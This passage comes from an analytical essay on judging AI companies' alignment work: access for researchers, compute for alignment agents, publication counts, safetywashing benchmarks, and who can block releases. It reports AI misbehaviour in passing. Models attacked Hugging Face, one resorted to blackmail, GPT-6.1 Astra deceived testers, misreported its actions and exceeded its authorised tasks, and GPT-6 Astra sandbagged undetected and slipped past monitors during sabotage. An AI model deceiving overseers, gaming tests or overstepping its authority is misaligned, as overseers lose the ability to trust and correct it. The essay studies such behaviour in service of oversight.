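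Employees have much better access to a company's models than outsiders do. The survey asked companies about the deepest access they gave any outside tester before releasing a recent model. OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers a version without safety training or filters, while Google DeepMind reported giving them one with some filters turned off. None of the three reported letting outsiders retrain the model or examine its internal workings directly, although the survey offered both as answers. If a company's own alignment researchers can't do these things either, there may be nobody doing them for that model.

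Third, alignment researchers need help from engineers. A researcher may have a good idea for changing a model's training but not know the training software well enough to make the change safely. Engineers also have to build the isolated environments in which researchers can test a dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI introduced after its models attacked Hugging Face "required substantial engineering work". Engineers can't help with research while they spend months on such a project.

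OpenAI's response to the breach is some evidence of its priorities. The company paused many computing jobs until it could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is better evidence than a general promise because capacity was scarce and other teams had to wait. It would be stronger if OpenAI published how long alignment researchers waited.

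More access isn't always better, because giving every alignment researcher a copy of a company's newest model would increase the risk of theft. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let hundreds of engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company can support the research without handing out copies by letting researchers run approved experiments on a secured system and answering their requests quickly.

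An auditor could measure access with a few dates. Suppose the first usable version of a model exists on 1 March, alignment researchers can query it from 20 April, and it launches on 4 May. The researchers have had access for 14 of the 64 days before launch. The auditor could also ask whether and when they could retrain the model, and how long engineers took to answer their last ten requests. Outsiders will rarely get these figures, but staff already know them roughly.

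### When AI agents do the research

OpenAI's 2023 plan for automated alignment researchers has become partly real. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents worked on ten alignment failures that tests could measure. Such agents need compute both to operate and to run their experiments. With more chips, a company can run more agents at once without hiring anyone.

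This makes headcount much less informative. If OpenAI's alignment teams used agents at the same rate as its whole research organisation, 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday, people would account for only about 15% of the workdays.

Headcount could even rank two companies the wrong way round. Suppose that two companies have the same amount of compute, and that 1% of it can run agents that do 200 workdays of alignment research each day. Company A has 100 alignment researchers and gives their agents 1% of its compute, so it gets 300 workdays of effort a day. Company B has 30 researchers and gives their agents 5%, so it gets 1,030. Company B gets more than three times as much effort, even though Company A looks more than three times as committed by headcount. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this kind is plausible wherever agents do most of the work.

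But an agent's workday may be worth less than an experienced researcher's. At Company B, each person would have to supervise about 33 workdays of agent research every day, which is more than anyone can check carefully. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' warning about misleading proxies applies here, because a large volume of unchecked results could make a company more confident without making its models safer.

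Compute is therefore a better measure of how much alignment research a company can do, and staff numbers are becoming a measure of how well it can check the results. An assessor should ask for both figures, along with the share of agents' findings that a person examines before anyone relies on them. Company B might gain more from hiring 30 more researchers than from doubling its compute.

Automated research is also much easier to interrupt. If a company moves 50 human researchers to a product launch, some will object or tell a journalist, but the company can take chips away from alignment agents overnight. Suppose alignment research gets 11% of compute for ten weeks and 1% for the three weeks before a launch. The average for the quarter is about 8.7%, so the company would meet the pledge suggested above, even though the research nearly stopped when the new model most needed examining. To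 prevent this, a pledge for automated research needs a weekly minimum as well as a quarterly share.

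## What can published research tell an outsider?

Outsiders cannot see how much computing power a company gives to alignment research, but they can read its published papers. A good paper shows that the company employs capable researchers and let them finish a project. It is much weaker evidence of how much alignment research the company does, because the company chooses what to publish.

### What the counts found

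In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, including some on misuse as well as alignment. They searched the companies' websites, added preprints whose first author worked at one of the three, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

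A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers 55,794 company and university papers accepted by three large machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two studies used different categories, so the table pairs the closest equivalents.

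| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback, and supervising models | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness and attacks on models | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Risks from several AIs interacting | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
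| Model organisms (models made misaligned on purpose, for study) | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI to see which subjects companies neglect. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. About 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects after release, compared with 6% at the universities. After dividing credit among co-authors, the researchers found nine company papers on medicine, eight on misinformation, and six on behaviour such as persuasion and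 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some. Much of this gap lies outside alignment research, but sycophancy is an alignment failure many users will have encountered.

### Why company totals are hard to compare

Counted the same way, Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. DeepMind is unlikely to have done 15 times as much research as either rival. Citation counts can mislead too. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

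Companies also publish in different places. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke (2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, and Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank the two equally. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its alignment work on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched but agreed to add.

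A study of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion had a similar problem because it left out blog posts and technical reports, according to an article from Science reposted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. The study found only eight OpenAI researchers with five or more papers, at a company of about 4,500 people.

Even a complete list of publications would give a misleading picture of how much of a company's research is on safety, because companies keep most of their capabilities research on language models to themselves. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of each. Safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth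 of its projects. If the company then stops publishing capabilities research, safety's share of its publications rises to 100%, even though its research hasn't changed.

### Easy topics produce more papers

A team can often test an interpretability method on a small open model within months. A team studying whether a model will still behave well in untested situations might spend two years on a method that fails. The first team will publish more, even if the second team's problem is more important.

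The conference count also makes some active fields look almost empty. Control and model organisms together account for only 14 of the 2,328 conference papers. Yet *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) started from 93 research proposals pitched to fellows at Anthropic, and these were two of the three fields the proposals came from. Some work in these fields appears on blogs or under other labels.

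An assessor can learn more from the topics of a company's papers than from the number of papers. The assessor can check what the company has published in the past year on deception, or on models that recognise tests, and whether it continued after a first paper, since one paper may be the work of a single enthusiast who has since left.

### When a safety score measures capability

Safetywashing means presenting work or policies as safety progress when they do little to reduce risk. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, allow it. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a larger model and announce that it is safer.

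They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using the same statistical technique that Ellul and Yerramilli used for banks. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

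| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31% |
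| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the first three rows look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability.

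Calibration shows how this can happen by accident. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but claims 80% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and claims 60%. A's Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and B's is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A gets the better, lower score even though B is perfectly calibrated, because the second term rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a 20% correlation.

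Ren and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind has cited results from part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric. That part consists of questions with clear answers, included to check comprehension, and scores on it have a 77% correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues use two benchmarks to represent alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure which answers people like. Neither tests whether a model blackmails engineers or sabotages code. The paper concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but its evidence doesn't support that for alignment research as a whole. Its sycophancy result suggests that some alignment failures get worse with capability, which is a reason to study them.

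A correlation across models also doesn't show that a particular method failed. If researchers apply a new training method to one model, and its TruthfulQA score rises while its capabilities stay the same, the method caused the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Their study covers only 26 models, so the 62% correlation it measured for Chatbot Arena is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

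When a company reports a better safety score, the useful comparison is with an equally capable model, or with the same model before the safety training. If the company reports only that its new model scores better than its old one, outsiders can't tell whether its safety research contributed to the improvement.

### Does alignment research mainly improve the product?

Some critics go further and argue that alignment, as companies practise it, is product development. Ren and colleagues describe one version of this criticism, in which researchers reduce human values to customers' preferences about tasks such as summarising text and completing code. Delaney and colleagues partly support it, noting that training with human feedback began as a safety technique but that its largest benefit to companies is a more helpful chatbot. They expect companies to favour methods that bring benefits soon over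 speculative ones such as debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges.

Alignment research is still alignment research when a company can sell the result. The counts also include a good deal of work with a weaker commercial motive. Excluding all of the companies' papers on human feedback and robustness leaves 39 of the 80. Nineteen of those concern interpretability, whose economic benefits Delaney and colleagues call indirect. Three concern models that seek power, and companies may even have a commercial incentive to avoid this research, because restraining such behaviour could make an AI agent less useful.

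The critics are probably right about much of the published work but wrong about the rest. Research that makes a product less appealing is the most informative for an assessor. If users enjoy flattery, for example, a company that publishes a method for reducing it and then uses that method gives up some of its product's appeal.

### Experts disagree about quality

Experts could be unreliable judges of which company does the best work. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 AI-written research proposals. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

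The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement reached 68% for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on those pairs was 77%. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures would be lower for a typical pair of proposals, because these pairs are clear cases.

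If every pair had one right answer and the researchers made independent mistakes, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement would mean about 87%. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading wouldn't remove the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

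A commenter on *TASTE* fairly objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and finished papers with results may be easier to judge. But an expert rushing through a stack of papers from five companies faces much the same problem. An assessor should use several reviewers, let them discuss their scores, and treat small differences between companies as ties. AI models can't yet replace these reviewers, since the best one tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

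### Who decides what a company publishes?

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending models against attack can help the attackers, and that some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them helps competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper. An outsider can't tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

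The public evidence of restrictions is strongest for Google DeepMind, though still thin. Strauss and colleagues found that its published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite press reports that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and mention its shift towards building Gemini. Finke writes that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get permission to publish, but this claim is second-hand and comes without figures. Yet DeepMind's researchers appear on more of the conference safety papers than researchers from either rival.

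Companies have also published results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that one of its models resorted to blackmail, and later that an early fix had worked mainly in the test. *TASTE*, which Anthropic co-wrote, found that the company's Opus 5 model performed near chance at judging safety proposals. OpenAI publicly described its models' attack on Hugging Face and admitted that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training.

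These disclosures deserve different amounts of credit. Anthropic's blackmail study also embarrassed its rivals, and openness helps the company's reputation with the researchers it wants to hire. Hugging Face could have described the attack itself if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI's admission about training deserves more credit, because outsiders would probably never have found the mistake. None of them shows how many bad results stayed private.

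An auditor could find out whether a company's approval rules undermine its research from a log of every paper that researchers submitted, showing the dates, the decision, who made it, and why. Suppose that in one year a company approves 48 of 50 papers with neutral or flattering results, after a typical wait of three weeks, but only 12 of 20 unflattering ones, after a typical wait of 14 weeks. The gap needs an explanation, and the company might have a good one if the eight rejected unflattering papers describe working attacks on its safeguards and it sent them privately to other developers. But if those papers describe a model that hides its mistakes, and the executive responsible for selling that model rejected them, the rules are undermining the research.

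The auditor should also compare some first drafts with the published versions, since a company can approve a paper after removing its most worrying result. Papers that nobody submitted won't appear in the log. If the company registered studies before starting them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, outsiders could see which ones never led to a publication. The company could delay listing the few studies whose titles alone would help an attacker.

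A long delay in approving a paper can matter almost as much as a refusal. If approval takes six months and the company releases a new model every two months, its customers may by then be using a model three releases newer than the one the paper describes.

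## Who can act on what alignment research finds?

Alignment researchers at the leading AI companies can report a dangerous finding, but the public evidence suggests that few of them, if any, can stop a release because of it. The chief executive or other senior leaders make that decision, and a board can sometimes reverse it. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back for safety reasons in 2026, so an assessor has to look at what companies do as well as at their rules.

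### Four degrees of authority

Suppose researchers discover, two weeks before a launch, that a new model lies to its testers about what it has done. What happens next depends on the authority of the researchers, or of a safety committee that takes up their report.

| Degree of authority | What the safety body can do | What a leader who still wants to launch has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion, which nobody has to request or answer | Nothing |
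| Recommend, subject to override | Give a recommendation that the company's process requires | Reject the recommendation |
| Block unless the board decides otherwise | Stop the launch until the board lifts the block | Persuade the board |
| Block outright | Stop the launch until it is satisfied | Fix the problem or change the safety body's mind |

The biggest difference is between a recommendation, which a leader can quickly override alone, and a block that only the board can lift. To lift a block on a model that showed deceptive behavior in testing, the leader has to explain to the directors why the company should sell it. The directors may well agree, but at least someone other than the leader will have considered the finding.

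An absolute right to block a release isn't always better, because tests for deception are sometimes wrong. Suppose a company builds 20 models a year, two of them deceptive, and its test flags 80% of deceptive models and 20% of honest ones. The test would flag, on average, 1.6 deceptive models and 3.6 honest ones a year, so about seven in ten flags would be false alarms. Someone has to weigh each flag against the consequences of delay, and a board can do that under less pressure to meet a launch date than a chief executive faces.

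### From researcher to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to trace the case of the lying model through them step by step. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it responds. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

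OpenAI's framework doesn't track lying to testers as a capability, so lying matters mainly when the model has also reached High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI then has to show that its safeguards would hold against a misaligned model. If the model lies, the company can't easily argue that the model's values are reliable, but it can still argue that monitors would catch any harmful action or that the model lacks the access to do harm. If the model hides its abilities during tests, OpenAI also has to correct for that when it estimates them. But a deceptive model with moderate abilities might trigger none of these requirements.

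The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards, and it tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, has the final say and can accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", so leaders can also decide without its participation.

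There should at least be a record of any override. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A leader who knows that colleagues can read the recommendation may hesitate to reject it without a good reason.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, appears to go further. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who makes deployment decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers alignment more directly, with a scale for loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier if it performs like a human expert on long tasks and can reliably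 evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory.

By November 2026, a model also needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording does not require a referral, and if nobody refers the lying model to the group, there is no recommendation for a leader to override.

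OpenAI has given its staff more authority earlier in a model's development. Since the summer, its monitoring system has alerted the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That is a big improvement on June, when an alert failed to stop the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face breach. This authority is also much easier to grant than the power to postpone a launch, because pausing one job costs the company far less.

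### Who decides at the other companies?

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company committed to keeping this post, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

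The company will listen to an officer that senior, and high rank seems to have helped risk officers at banks. But a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success. Even if the officer can formally refuse to approve a model, a researcher who finds that a model lies still has to persuade one of the people running the company.

It is harder to tell who at Google DeepMind can act on a finding. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending its framework to misalignment and internal use of models, but could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google may have such a body and not describe it clearly, but that would still be a problem for a researcher with an urgent finding, who needs to know where to take it.

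The institute found no procedure at xAI for making a deployment decision when a threshold is breached. Meta's framework describes risks in more detail than before, but the institute asked Meta to add measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. The placements in the table are rough.

| Company | Who judges safety | Closest degree of authority | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend, subject to override | Leaders can decide without it |
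| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Somewhere between recommending and blocking | The officer has come from the company's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Probably recommend | Whether anyone but the executives can halt a deployment |
| Meta | Unclear | Too little evidence to place | Whether anyone checks that the company follows its framework |
| xAI | Unclear | Advise at most | Crossing a threshold need not affect a release |

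The placements for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the least certain, because they rest on an index that uses only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

### Weaker pledges to pause

A framework can also limit the leaders' discretion in advance by committing the company to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

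Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute describes the new version as a walk-back on pausing. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). Its leaders already had that freedom, so the clarification adds nothing. A duty to pause is useful because it applies even when leaders would rather carry on.

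Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after announcing, on 10 February, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. If a model reached that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. The company admitted that the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

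The rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment to stop much more than its commitment to explain. The company had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy requires risk reports covering all its deployed models. A reader could still suspect that Anthropic dropped a rule just before it applied. Anthropic publishes most new versions with the changes marked, so readers can check this kind of suspicion.

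If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for its safeguards.

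Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the institute's grades, but it matters less for its claims about the pledges, at least where a company's own documents show the change.

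The companies' main argument against pausing alone is that it would give the lead to someone else, who may be less careful. This argument is strongest when a company has a short lead, a reckless rival and a problem that would take years to solve. A company six months ahead can stop for four months and still be in front. A company one month ahead can't, but little is lost if the rival that overtakes it is equally careful.

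The institute's reviewers describe the changes as moving the goalposts and think they have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Their objection has some force even if each company is sincere. Competition is the main reason a company would want to break a pledge to pause, so an exception for competition releases the company when the pledge is most needed. If every company waits for the others to pause, none will. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a coordinated slowdown, but none has committed to slowing down first. The institute also notes that their proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it, and who would judge.

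OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for a coordinated agreement. It announced the pause in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI released its most capable model yet about two weeks after the announcement, so a company can evidently pause some training alone for a few weeks and still release better models. It is less clear whether any company would stop alone for a year.

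### What OpenAI's board can force

Since OpenAI's restructuring, its Safety and Security Committee has been part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from OpenAI's leaders. The board can reverse a decision to release a model, or order a different course of action. The board's power is stronger than any the Safety Advisory Group has, because the chief executive has no right to override the board.

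But the board can use its power only if the directors hear about the problem. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require leaders to tell it each time they reject the advisory group's recommendation. In the example of the lying model, the chief executive could overrule the group and launch the next day, and the committee might learn of the disagreement only afterwards. By then customers may depend on the model, which makes withdrawing it much harder than delaying it would have been.

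OpenAI could fix this by sending every override to the committee automatically and holding the launch for five working days. The directors would rarely need to intervene, but a leader who overrode a recommendation would know that the directors were going to read it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to go further and abolish the override. That would give more power to a group that the leaders appoint, so OpenAI would probably have to change how its members are appointed too.

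Formal power can also be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Delaying one model is less drastic and may be easier for directors to defend, but they would still face opposition from a chief executive, staff and investors who wanted the launch.

### What Anthropic's Trust and founders can force

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares have no financial value but let it elect a majority of the directors. The founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so they win any ordinary vote on which they agree.

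Anthropic's employees have another class of shares that vote only on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

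According to Anthropic, the Trust gained new powers in April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. None of these powers lets it delay a launch. If the trustees learned about the lying model at a briefing, they could ask for a review, and the reviewer might confirm the finding. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors to act, or replace some of them with people who would. There probably wouldn't be time for all this in the two weeks before the launch.

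The Trust is therefore better suited to changing how Anthropic handles such findings in general than to stopping a particular model. For instance, it could choose directors who insist on seeing every serious alignment finding before a release.

The founders' share can help safety as long as the founders are careful. Investors who wanted a faster release could not outvote them, and neither could a rival that bought a large stake on the stock market. But the share protects the founders just as well if they become less careful. If they wanted to launch and the Trust resisted, the employees could hold the deciding votes, and many of them have a lot of money in the company.

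The law seems less of an obstacle than people might assume. A critic in the LessWrong discussion argues that, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board could dismiss the chief executive even if it expected the share price to collapse, provided it had properly considered shareholders' interests. The critic still doubts that the Trust is a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic's general counsel had apparently described the board's freedom more narrowly. Directors who accept that narrower description are unlikely to use the wider freedom the law may give them.

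### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. A company executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

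Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, a real cost, though restricting a model also advertises how powerful it is. It restricted the model because of its capability, not because of a finding that it was misaligned. The case is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will hold back a dangerous product, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a model that lies to its testers. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. A government could therefore block a model outright, and it isn't clear that any safety body inside the company can do the same.

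OpenAI's first major delay of the year was also mostly about hacking. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

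Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold, but it is unclear whether OpenAI fully complied. The rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued under stricter controls while many other jobs remained paused. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that the stricter controls were the safeguards. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in August it was still promising the update. OpenAI was interpreting the rule as it went along, with no outside judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* adds that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

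The next case is much closer to the lying model. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. These are alignment findings, and they changed a decision about a major product.

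Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said publicly that the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, so their finding seems to have reached whoever made the decision. The delay doesn't show whether the researchers could have insisted on it over Altman's objection, because if he agreed with them, they needed only the right to advise him.

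How much the company gave up is also hard to judge. Rai describes the model as shelved, while the Associated Press describes it as delayed. Mowshowitz was soon looking ahead to a version 6.2, and a company gives up much less by skipping one version than by going without a new model. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers want agents that follow instructions.

### Releases that went ahead

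OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a worrying result, less than four weeks before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

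OpenAI had reasons to release GPT-6 Astra anyway. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The temptation tests are stronger evidence than the flags because they recorded what the models tried to do. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning might receive fewer of them without behaving any better. But a model that recognised the temptation as a test might behave well only there. A reasonable person could have released GPT-6 Astra on this evidence, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the bad result on launch day. But it accepted less reliable monitoring than before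 for its most capable model.

This was a release despite an unwelcome finding, which is different from a release over the objections of the staff who made the finding. Outsiders will learn about many more delays than overruled objections. A company that postpones a launch for safety reasons often has to explain the delay to customers and can expect some praise. When researchers are overruled, the company has good reason to keep quiet, and so do the researchers if they want to keep their jobs. The public record therefore probably makes companies look more responsive to their researchers than they are.

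### Why one delay proves little

A costly decision, such as delaying a major model, is still better evidence than a written rule. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to act on serious alignment findings or to ignore them. If 95% of companies that act on findings publish good rules, and so do 80% of those that ignore them, then reading good rules should raise the assessor's confidence that the company acts on findings from 50% to only 54%. If 60% of companies that act on findings would delay a major model in a given year, compared with 20% of the others, then a delay should raise that confidence from 50% to 75%.

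These percentages are invented, and circumstances can change them a lot. OpenAI announced its September delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about safety, and a week after it paused training because its agents had entered government websites without permission. Altman had recently joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A company that cared little about alignment might also have delayed a model that week. If the chance of a delay were 70% for a company that acts on findings and 50% for one that ignores them, the same delay would raise the assessor's confidence to only 58%.

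Several delays would be more convincing than one, but only if they had different causes. Three independent delays, each three times as likely at a company that acts on its findings as at one that doesn't, would raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to 96%. OpenAI's decisions in August and September came within two months of each other, while the Hugging Face breach was still recent, so they are weaker evidence than two independent delays. A delay in a quiet year, with a rival about to launch and no politicians watching, would be stronger evidence than either decision.

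The assessor also needs to know how many findings did not lead to a delay. A company that postponed a launch over the only serious alignment problem its researchers raised that year has an excellent record. If they raised twelve and the company acted on one, it may have chosen the one that was easiest to fix or hardest to hide. OpenAI already documents its advisory group's recommendations, so it could publish how many its leaders rejected each year without describing any model.

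## Can staff raise concerns, and what do departures show?

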